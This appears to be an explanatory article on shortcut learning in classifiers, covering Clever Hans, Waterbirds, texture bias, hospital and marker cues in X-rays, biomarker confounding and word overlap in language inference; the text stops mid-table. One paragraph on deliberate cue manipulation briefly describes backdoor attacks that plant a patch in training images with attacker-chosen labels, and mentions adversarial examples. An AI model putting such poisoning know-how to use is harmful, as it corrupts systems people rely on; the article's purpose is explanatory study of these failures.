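# Shortcut features and confident misclassification when a learned cue stops tracking what it stood for

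## What is a shortcut feature, and what happens when its correlation breaks?

A shortcut feature is a pattern in a classifier's input that predicts the correct label in the training data, but is not part of the thing the label names and may not predict the label in other data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "healthy" for a chest scan. The target property is what its builders want it to detect, which here is the animal or the disease. The program receives only numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and must infer the label from cues, which are measurable patterns in those numbers that carry information about the target property. The outline of the animal is a cue for "cow", and so is grass, because people mostly photograph cows in fields.

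In standard training, engineers collect labelled examples but don't specify which cues the program should use. An optimisation procedure adjusts the program's parameters to reduce the average error on those examples as far as it can, and any cue that lowers the error can end up in the resulting rule. The cow's outline is a core feature, a cue that belongs to the target property and keeps predicting it when circumstances change. A cow on a beach still has that outline, but there is no grass around it.

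Grass predicts cows in pictures because cows graze. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls such correlations world-induced, in contrast to sampling-induced ones, which exist only because of how someone gathered the data. For example, every waterbird picture in a collection might carry a photographer's signature while no landbird picture does. The survey also notes that whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the water in the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. Identifying a shortcut therefore requires knowing what the label is for, which the pixels alone don't show.

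### Scores, probabilities and confidence

A typical neural-network classifier computes a score for every label and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results over all labels. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) gives the usual definition of confidence as the largest of these probabilities, which is the probability of the label the classifier outputs. If the only labels are "cow" and "camel", with scores of 4 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the confidence is 0.95. Scores of 104 and 101 would give the same result because only the gap of 3 matters. The probabilities must also add up to one, so even for a photo of an empty meadow, the classifier divides all the probability between "cow" and "camel".

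Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that, of all the inputs for which a model gives some label a probability of 0.3, 30% should have that label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applies the same requirement to the predicted label, whose probability should match the real chance that it is correct. Calibration describes a whole population of inputs, so a classifier can be well calibrated on one population and badly calibrated on another.

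### Clever Hans

The best-known case of a shortcut is that of Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to read, do sums and know the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1911). Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests with numeral cards the questioner had seen, but in 8% of 49 tests with cards nobody present had seen. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

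The cue turned out to be head movements that the questioners didn't know they were making. Hans started tapping when they bent forward slightly to watch his hoof after posing a problem. He stopped when they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head as the count reached the right number.

Here the target property was the answer to the problem, and the shortcut feature was the posture of a person who knew it. The two always occurred together in ordinary shows, so Hans would have kept performing impressively in further shows without revealing how he did it.

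### Why the ordinary test does not expose a shortcut

Engineers usually test a classifier under the same conditions it was trained in, as the crowds did with Hans. They split their labelled data at random, train on one part and score the classifier on the other, the test set. A random split gives both parts the same distribution, so each combination of cue and label appears at about the same rate in both.

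In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing once position no longer matched category.

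Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested levels, using the example of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The widest level contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel, for example, fails even in training because moons have white pixels too. The next level contains the rules that fit the training set. Some of these depend on accidents of the particular training pictures and fail the ordinary test. At least three rules pass it: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. Only the shape rule, the intended one, still works when someone moves or resizes the objects. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the ordinary test but fail this harder one.

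If position and shape agree in every picture that the source produces, the two rules give the same answers and so get the same score on a test set of any size. Which rule a network learns must then depend on something besides the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a common design for images, could not have taken this shortcut because of how it is built.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two situations. In the first, the shortcut feature raises the test score. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph lacks, so the best-scoring rule for such photographs has to use the ink. In the second, which the paper calls underspecification, the core feature alone would earn full marks, as with the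 stars and moons, but the test score doesn't favor it over the shortcut. The sign of underspecification is that networks that differ only in the random seed used in training score alike on the ordinary test, then behave differently on tests designed to probe particular cues. If networks learned shortcuts only because they raise the score, as the ink does, one would expect these networks to share the same defect.

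The distinction bears on how to define a shortcut feature at all, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still has no single formal definition. They find three readings in use: a cue that works on familiar data and fails when the distribution shifts, a cue whose link to the label is not causal, and a cue that is brittle under adversarial attack. ("Spurious feature" is a near-synonym for all of this, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, remark.)

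*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label beyond what the core feature carries during training, but carries no such extra information in deployment. The ink marks fit this definition well. The position of the stars does not, because shape already determines every training label and position adds no information, yet the network still relied on position. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by including the model in the definition. They take pairs of inputs that match on one feature and differ on the other, and ask which feature's differences affect the model's answers more than they should. Under their definition, a cue is a shortcut for a particular trained model, and only in comparison with another cue.

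### A thousand photographs

Suppose a training set holds 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. 475 of the cows stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 of the camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. A rule that uses only the background ("grass means cow, sand means camel") is right for 950 of the 1,000 photographs, or 95%, and it will score about 95% on a new test set from the same source. Suppose also that a rule based on the animal's shape is 93% accurate on any background, because some of the animals are distant or half hidden. Hermann and colleagues call these figures the predictivity of each cue, the share of cases in which it indicates the right label.

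| Source of the photographs | Background agrees with label | Background rule correct | Shape rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training set | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Agreement falls to half | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| Agreement nearly reverses | 5% | 5% | 93% |

The background rule's accuracy equals the rate of agreement. On the ordinary test it beats the shape rule by two points, so an engineer choosing by test score would pick it. At 50% agreement the background carries no information, and the rule is right half the time. At 5% the background is as informative as before, but it usually indicates the wrong class, so the rule is wrong 19 times in 20.

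The background rule's confidence stays the same when its accuracy falls. Suppose the rule assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of its answers. That is perfectly calibrated on the training source, where 95% of its answers are right. Grass and sand look the same everywhere, so the rule still assigns 0.95 when only half of its answers are right, or only one in twenty.

The background rule misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass, and it gets every other photograph right. Each photograph it misclassifies is a cue conflict, an input in which the shortcut feature points to one label and the core feature to another. The rule's 95% accuracy is therefore an average of 0% on the conflicts and 100% on the rest, and it changes only when the proportion of conflicts changes. The 50 conflicts are also the only training photographs that count against the rule. If the two features had agreed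 in all 1,000 photographs, as they did for the stars and moons, the training set would have contained no evidence against it.

Photographs from the lower two rows of the table are out of distribution, meaning they come from a source whose statistics differ from those of the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, from semantic shift, in which that relation changes. The shift here is covariate for the whole photograph, since a cow on sand is still a cow, but semantic for the background alone, since the chance that grass goes with "cow" has dropped from 95% to 50% or to 5%.

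### Three ways the correlation can break

The cue may be absent while the property is present. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that failed on cows at the beach, where the usual grass was missing. Similarly, when Hans wore blinders, the problem still had an answer, but he could not see the questioner's head, which signalled it. The classifier's output then depends on what replaces the missing cue. A rule that uses only the background has no cue when the cow stands against a blank studio wall, but sand gives it a cue for the wrong label, which makes the case a cue conflict.

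The cue may also appear without the property. Geirhos and colleagues mention a lush, hilly landscape with no animals in it, which a network might label as a herd of grazing sheep. Hans would start to tap whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note, whether or not anyone had asked a question. Errors like these are easy to miss in testing. A test set made up entirely of animal photographs contains no empty meadows, so a builder can measure accuracy on cows in many settings without learning how the network labels a meadow with no animals.

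Someone may also manipulate the cue deliberately. When Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times; 26 tests of this sort gave similar results. An attacker with access to the training data can plant the cue. In a backdoor attack, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes it, the attacker adds something like a small coloured patch to a few training images and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing, so that the model later assigns that label to any image with the patch. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose and often imperceptibly to make a classifier err, are at least closely related. A high test score offers little protection against such manipulation, because it depends on how often the cue and label agree in the test data, and someone who picks the inputs has no reason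 to keep to that rate.

A model may give a wrong answer after such a break because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it relied on the shortcut, so experimenters often swap the cues to distinguish the two causes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this with robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In the training data, task A always appears with one irrelevant visual cue and task B with another, and the test swaps the pairs. The paper measures how often the robot completes the instructed task and, separately, how often it attempts the task that used to go with the cue. A robot that relied on the cue would attempt that other task, while one that just performed poorly in a new scene would score low on both measures.

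## How heavily do trained classifiers lean on shortcuts?

Accuracy can fall on new data for reasons other than a shortcut, so researchers measure a classifier's reliance on a cue by changing only that cue in the input, or by comparing only cases in which the cue is the same. The measured reliance varies a lot, sometimes even between networks trained on the same data.

### Texture against shape

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the usual training set for image classifiers. Many researchers assumed that networks trained on it recognised objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on four such networks and 97 people.

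The researchers first tested the networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, which keep an object's outline but remove its surface texture. The networks recognised far fewer of these images than people did. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation. The networks had trained on natural photographs, and networks tend to do badly on images that look very different from their training data.

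They therefore made 1,280 images, across 16 categories, in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface of another. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so a network that missed the cat in the combined picture had recognised it in the original. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category, with instructions that favoured neither cue.

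Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the cat with the elephant's skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its top three labels was a cat. Its confidence in this wrong label was only a little lower than the 71.1% it gave "tabby cat" on the ordinary photograph.

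The errors went mostly to the category that the texture came from, whereas a network merely confused by odd pictures would have spread them over many categories. This is much better evidence of reliance on texture than the silhouette results. The percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images was hard for both people and networks. ResNet-50's 22.1% is therefore the share of shape answers among those that matched either cue, and its accuracy at recognising shapes was lower.

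*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) describes a smaller test that gave a similar result. The researchers laid the surface of one object over the silhouette of another and showed 40 such pictures to the network VGG-19. It ranked the shape's label first for only 5 of them, and 209th on average. Shape mattered more for artifacts and other rigid objects than for animals, so a single network's reliance on texture can vary by category.

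Texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than grass, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, while grass is not part of a cow. A cat-shaped thing with elephant skin arguably has no correct label, but the experiment doesn't need one because it measures how far networks differ from people, who almost always go by shape. Texture is therefore a shortcut if the builders wanted the classifier to agree with people about what an object is, which they usually do.

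Geirhos and colleagues also found that the preference depends on the training pictures. They repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on it. Its preference for shape was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Ordinary training may not produce this preference because small patches of texture are enough to classify most ImageNet pictures fairly well. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of the ordinary pictures, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

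Researchers still disagree about whether the training pictures are the main cause. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that more data will not fix it. The retrained ResNet-50 fits this view poorly, because it reached 81% with the same architecture, though that is still well below the human 95.9%. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) take the other side in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, reporting that a training regime modelled on the development of human sight produces networks that rely on shape.

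### Newer networks and the same test

The four networks of 2018 are old, and their successors may behave differently. In September 2026, a team led by Mugihiko Kato and Biyu He at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. According to the dpa-AFX report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the team systematically altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and some became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. In others, many small copies of objects filled the frame, which preserved the inner detail but destroyed the overall shape.

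No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. The networks did consistently worse than people when the silhouette was the only cue. Models trained on both images and text came closer to human accuracy overall, but they lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) repeats Biyu He's comment, quoted by the journal, that current vision models don't fully resemble people despite training on an enormous number of photographs that people took.

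The silhouette result alone is open to the objection Geirhos and colleagues raised about their own silhouettes, that a solid black cat is an unusual picture for a network. A follow-up experiment partly answers this objection. The team filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named the objects easily, while most of the networks failed. Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* (2026) lists crossword puzzles, window grilles and chain mail among the networks' answers for cats and butterflies. These answers fit the crosses, so the fill had outweighed the outline, though it would be harsh to call the answers simply wrong when the crosses were in the picture.

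Another recent experiment suggests that the preference for texture has weakened. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used computer models of objects to make 120,000 pictures, replacing each object's texture with another. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, five top-performing networks identified the shape in 35% of trials on average and the texture in 27%. Shape accounted for about 56% of the answers that matched either cue, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 in 2018, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the pictures were different.

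The networks were still poor at identifying shape. People identified it in 87% of trials, more often than the networks identified shape and texture combined. People had an advantage because the researchers told them which cue to name, and when asked for texture, they were right in 56% of trials. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* points out that the difference in instructions can't account for a gap this large. A network can evidently lose much of its preference for texture without becoming good at shape, and a score that only compares the two cues won't show this.

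Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested the second ability separately. They showed 50 people and 1,038 networks broken black-and-white outlines of objects such as bananas and shovels, with no competing texture. In an experiment on the same scale, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that people stayed highly accurate even when the edges were highly fragmented, a condition in which advanced vision systems often fail. Because such pictures contain no rival cue, the failures show a weakness with outlines but are not direct evidence of what the networks use instead.

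### Waterbirds and the worst group

Backgrounds are less debatable examples of shortcuts. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020) by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto land or water scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The dataset has become a standard benchmark for training methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses it as a running example.

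The training set has 4,795 pictures in four groups:

| Group | Training pictures |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 |

About 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups (each kind of bird on each background). Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the pictures, so they have little effect on average accuracy weighted by the training proportions. A network that got every one of them wrong could still average almost 99%.

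With standard training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures but only 60.0% on its worst group, where the shortcut misleads. It had classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it hadn't learned a rule for those exceptions that carried over to new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters, which makes it harder for a network to memorise individual pictures, average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, to 95.7%, while worst-group accuracy fell by almost 39 points, to 21.3%.

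Pasting the birds onto backgrounds makes the cause of the errors easier to identify. The training set had few waterbirds on land, but it had more than a thousand on water, and a waterbird looks the same when pasted onto a forest. If the network had been using only the bird, the number of birds in each setting would not have mattered much.

The same measure is harder to interpret when nobody has constructed the groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports it for two sets of patient records under standard training. On GRACE, a multinational registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, the average was 95.1% and the worst group was 93.3%. On MIMIC-IV, which holds intensive-care records, the figures were 80.0% and 72.1%. The under-represented groups differ by age and gender in GRACE, and by race and gender in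 MIMIC-IV. Such a group may do worse because the model relied on a misleading cue, because the training data had few such patients, or because their outcomes are harder to predict. The gap shows where the model fails, but finding out why takes another experiment.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran such an experiment on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from Indiana University as an outside test. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without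 it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on both of the first two sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The drop could have many causes, including differences in equipment, patients or how each hospital recorded its diagnoses.

The trained network could plausibly have used the hospital as a shortcut. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a separate network could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, higher than the trained network achieved in Indiana.

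The pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a cue, but none of this proves that it did. To find out, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets from the two sources, varying only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own sources. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one source as at the other, the network scored higher on those sources but not in Indiana. Since nothing else about the training sets had changed, the improvement came from recognising the hospital. This is stronger evidence than the original drop because the researchers controlled the correlation.

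In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, some developers used collections in which the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from another, so source matched diagnosis perfectly, as position matched shape for the stars and moons. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on data of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They reached an AUROC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collections, but only about 0.7 to 0.76 on X-rays from elsewhere.

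To find the cues, the researchers mapped the pixels that influenced the score. The maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. A highlighted region does not necessarily decide the answer, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited the X-rays, for example by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, and found that the networks' scores shifted. A left-or-right marker has no bearing on whether a patient has COVID-19, so this shift is hard to explain unless the networks were using the marker as a shortcut.

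### Tumour grade in place of a mutation

Many medical cues are spread across the whole image, so nobody can remove them the way they could swap a letter on an X-ray. Slides of tumour tissue contain cues like this. Developers train networks to predict biomarkers from the slides. Biomarkers are molecular features, such as gene mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. A mutation often occurs alongside other properties that also affect how the tissue looks, such as the tumour's grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue appears.

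In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood and colleagues (2026) tested for reliance on shortcuts using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They used stratification, testing the model separately within groups of patients who share the suspected shortcut. If a model recognises a mutation mainly by tumour grade, it should lose much of its accuracy among patients whose tumours all have the same grade. *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions*, in The Pathologist, describes the standard behind the test as an "ideal" model that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue.

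Dawood's replies to the journal's referees give AUROCs for TP53, a gene often mutated in cancer. One model predicted TP53 alone and another predicted several biomarkers at once. Both used features from TITAN, a large network pretrained on 330,000 slides with their pathology reports. They were trained on endometrial tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and tested externally on a second collection, CPTAC.

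| Model | TCGA, all cases | TCGA, high-grade only | CPTAC, all cases | CPTAC, high-grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 alone | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Within the first collection, restricting the test to high-grade tumours lowers one model's score by 0.06 and the other's by 0.09. These drops are real but modest, and both models still rank most high-grade cases correctly. Scores fall more on the second collection, where the single-biomarker model is close to guessing. Dawood attributes this to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in CPTAC.

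Another TP53 model fell from 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA to 0.36 on high-grade tumours in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. Dawood gives the same explanation, but it can't fully account for this result, because every tumour in the comparison is high-grade and a model that used only the grade category would score about 0.5. To score 0.36, the model must have used something that varies among high-grade tumours and whose relationship to TP53 status is reversed in CPTAC. That could be a finer difference in how abnormal the tissue looks, or some other property of the patients. One referee raised a broader version of this concern, suggesting that differences between populations might explain the results better than biology does.

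Stratification has a further weakness here. If a TP53 mutation helps to make a tumour high-grade, comparing only high-grade tumours would remove some of the legitimate evidence along with the shortcut, and even a good model would lose accuracy. How much of the drop to count against the models depends on how much the mutation affects grade, which can't be determined from the slides.

According to Warwick's announcement, republished by Technology Networks as *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, AI cancer models scored just over 80% on certain biomarker predictions, while tumour grade alone gave around 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so in those cases the models added about five percentage points to what a doctor could predict without them.

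Confusing two biomarkers can also lead to the wrong treatment. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair. Patients with the instability tend to respond to immunotherapy, whereas the BRAF mutation is treated with drugs that target it. Dawood found that models trained to predict either one lost substantial accuracy when tested on patients who all had the same status for the other. A model that detects a mixture of the two may be accurate overall but of little use for choosing between the drugs.

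The usual safeguard in medicine is to test a model on patients from another hospital. Dawood warns that performance on this test can rise or fall for the wrong reason. In breast cancer, for instance, performance depends partly on how closely oestrogen-receptor status follows tumour grade among the new patients. If the link is as strong as in the training data, a model that relies on grade to predict receptor status will pass.

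### Word overlap

Text is easier to edit than tissue, and an experimenter can write as many cue conflicts as necessary. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a common training set, the second sentence usually follows from the first when the first contains all of its words. They counted 2,158 training examples with this overlap in which the second sentence followed and 261 in which it didn't.

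Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 pairs of sentences like these. The second sentence followed from the first in half of the pairs. Every pair had high overlap, so a model that relied on overlap would label them all "follows" and get half of them wrong.

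The four models tested came close to judging sentence pairs by overlap alone. The best of them, BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, answered about 84% of ordinary MNLI questions correctly. On the pairs where overlap gave the right answer, the models' scores were near-perfect. On the pairs where it gave the wrong answer, all four scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, mostly near zero. A rule based on overlap predicts this pattern, whereas a general loss of accuracy on unfamiliar sentences should have caused mistakes on both halves.

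Even so, models that scored about 84% on MNLI varied widely in how much they relied on the shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random elements of the training. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

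## Why does training favour the shortcut when a better cue is available?

Among the thousand photographs of cows and camels, the background rule was right slightly more often than the shape rule, so minimising average error favoured it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that in regression models, too, some reliance on a spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the training source. Waterbirds needs a different explanation, because the bird determines the label in every picture, while the background matches it in only about 95%. A perfect bird rule would therefore beat a background rule even on the ordinary test, yet the ResNet-50 trained on those pictures still got 40% of its worst group wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for the cause in the training procedure and in how easily it learns different kinds of cue.

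### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues use both predictivity and availability to explain which cues a network relies on. Availability covers whatever makes a model more likely to use a cue than its predictivity would justify. For example, a cue that fills most of the picture may be more available than a small one, even if both predict the label equally well.

The researchers tested this idea on artificial data, where they could set the two properties separately. Each example contained a core cue and a shortcut cue, two numbers that each tended to be positive for one label and negative for the other. The researchers mixed these numbers into 100 input values. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its values by a constant. In other experiments, they hid the core cue behind nonlinear transformations that a model would have to undo.

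Two imperfect cues can predict better than one, so even the best possible classifier might use the shortcut a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied too heavily on the amplified one. With an amplification of 64, networks did so even when the shortcut was only 85% predictive. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

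To explain the role of nonlinearity, they analysed very wide two-layer networks, which are easier to treat mathematically. In a linear network, amplification did not affect how sensitive the output was to each cue. With ReLU units, the common kind that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the output is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever a_s²μ_s² is greater than a_c²μ_c². Here a is the amplification of each cue and μ is its average distance from zero, which rises with its predictivity. If the core cue is 90% predictive (μ = 1.28) and the shortcut is 85% predictive (μ = 1.04), the output is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the core cue.

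Informally, a linear model can compensate for a cue's large values by giving it a small weight, whereas a wide ReLU network in effect compares inputs by the angle between them. A strongly amplified cue largely determines that angle, so two inputs that share an amplified shortcut count as similar even when their core cues differ.

The theorem relies on strong simplifications, including unlimited network width, tightly clustered data and an approximate formula for the ReLU units. The difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The result therefore indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

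Experiments with images gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures containing a circle and a square, using each object's colour as a cue. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if that colour was less predictive. With Waterbirds pictures, they kept the bird 99% predictive and gradually made the background more predictive. Accuracy on pictures where the two cues conflicted fell much faster than the best possible classifier's would have.

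The Waterbirds result shows that something besides predictivity matters, but attributing it to "availability" mostly labels the gap without explaining it. Better evidence came when the researchers made the background less prominent by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of scenery or removing the scenery's colour. Accuracy then rose on images where the bird and background conflicted. Because they changed the background's prominence directly, the result doesn't depend on inferring availability from the network's mistakes.

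### Simple cues and complex ones

A cue may also be easy to use because its rule is simple. To tell white swans from bears, a classifier could use colour, which needs a single dividing line and fails only on polar bears. Shape would be more accurate but needs a more complicated boundary. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and defines a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces its best decision boundary needs.

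Researchers built datasets in which every cue predicted the label perfectly. Simple cues needed a single cut along a number line, while complex cues needed four because the label alternated across five stretches of the line. After training, the researchers scrambled the cues one group at a time. Scrambling all the complex cues had no effect on the network's answers, while scrambling the simple cue reduced its performance to guessing. The same happened with 249 complex cues and a single simple one. When the researchers removed the simple cue before training, networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex cues, so those cues were learnable.

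The result also held for pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a 1 above each truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Replacing the photographs did not change their answers, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In these experiments the simple cue was at least as good as the others, so relying on it didn't lower accuracy on the ordinary test. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple cue so that it was right only 95% of the time, while each complex cue remained perfect. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple cue and scored about 94% to 95% on new data. A wide search over training settings didn't help. The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, above the 95% possible with the simple cue alone,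 so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that didn't generalise.

Shah and colleagues also prove that, in a stylised version of the data, a network with one hidden layer learns to use the simple cue and almost ignores a perfectly predictive three-stretch cue. They hypothesise that real shortcuts in ordinary pictures tend to be simple, but their experiments don't test this, because the researchers decided in advance which cues would be simple.

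Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used more natural cues and made them equally predictive. In one training set of geometric figures, each label always came with its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of the four was enough for a perfect score. The test pictures mixed these cues, for example by giving a figure the colour of one label and the shape of another.

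All three kinds of network tested relied most on colour. The answers of a simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer matched the colour cue nearly 100% of the time and the other cues at the chance rate of one in three. A ResNet also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. With photographs of faces, the networks used ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age. The rankings hardly varied over ten random starting points.

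Scimeca and colleagues explain the rankings by the fact that many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complicated ones. Training that starts at a random point is therefore more likely to end at a simple rule. They measure complexity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule, which they can only estimate. The estimates correlate well with the rankings, but a correlation over a handful of cues is fairly weak support for a general law.

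Another experiment shows that simplicity and size are separate influences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed one pixel in every training picture of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. All pictures in a category had the same pixel set to the same colour. A ResNet-18 trained on them scored 15.56% on unaltered test pictures, compared with 94.01% after ordinary training. When the researchers moved the altered pixels to other pictures, the network's answer matched the pixel 72% of the time.

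The photographs were otherwise intact, and a network trained on the originals labelled 99.5% of the altered ones correctly. A cue that covers about a thousandth of the picture can displace everything else, so a shortcut doesn't need a large area. Size can still matter, because the two cues in the experiment with the circle and the square were both object colours and differed only in area.

### Gradient starvation

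These experiments show which cues a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the others afterwards. One explanation comes from the loss function that training usually minimises. Suppose a classifier for two labels computes one score, positive for "cow" and negative for "camel". The margin m of an example is the score if the correct label is "cow" and minus the score if it is "camel", so a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The size of its slope, 1/(1 + e^m), scales the example's effect on the weights in each training step and equals the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label.

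| Margin | Probability of the correct label | Pull on the weights |
|---|---|---|
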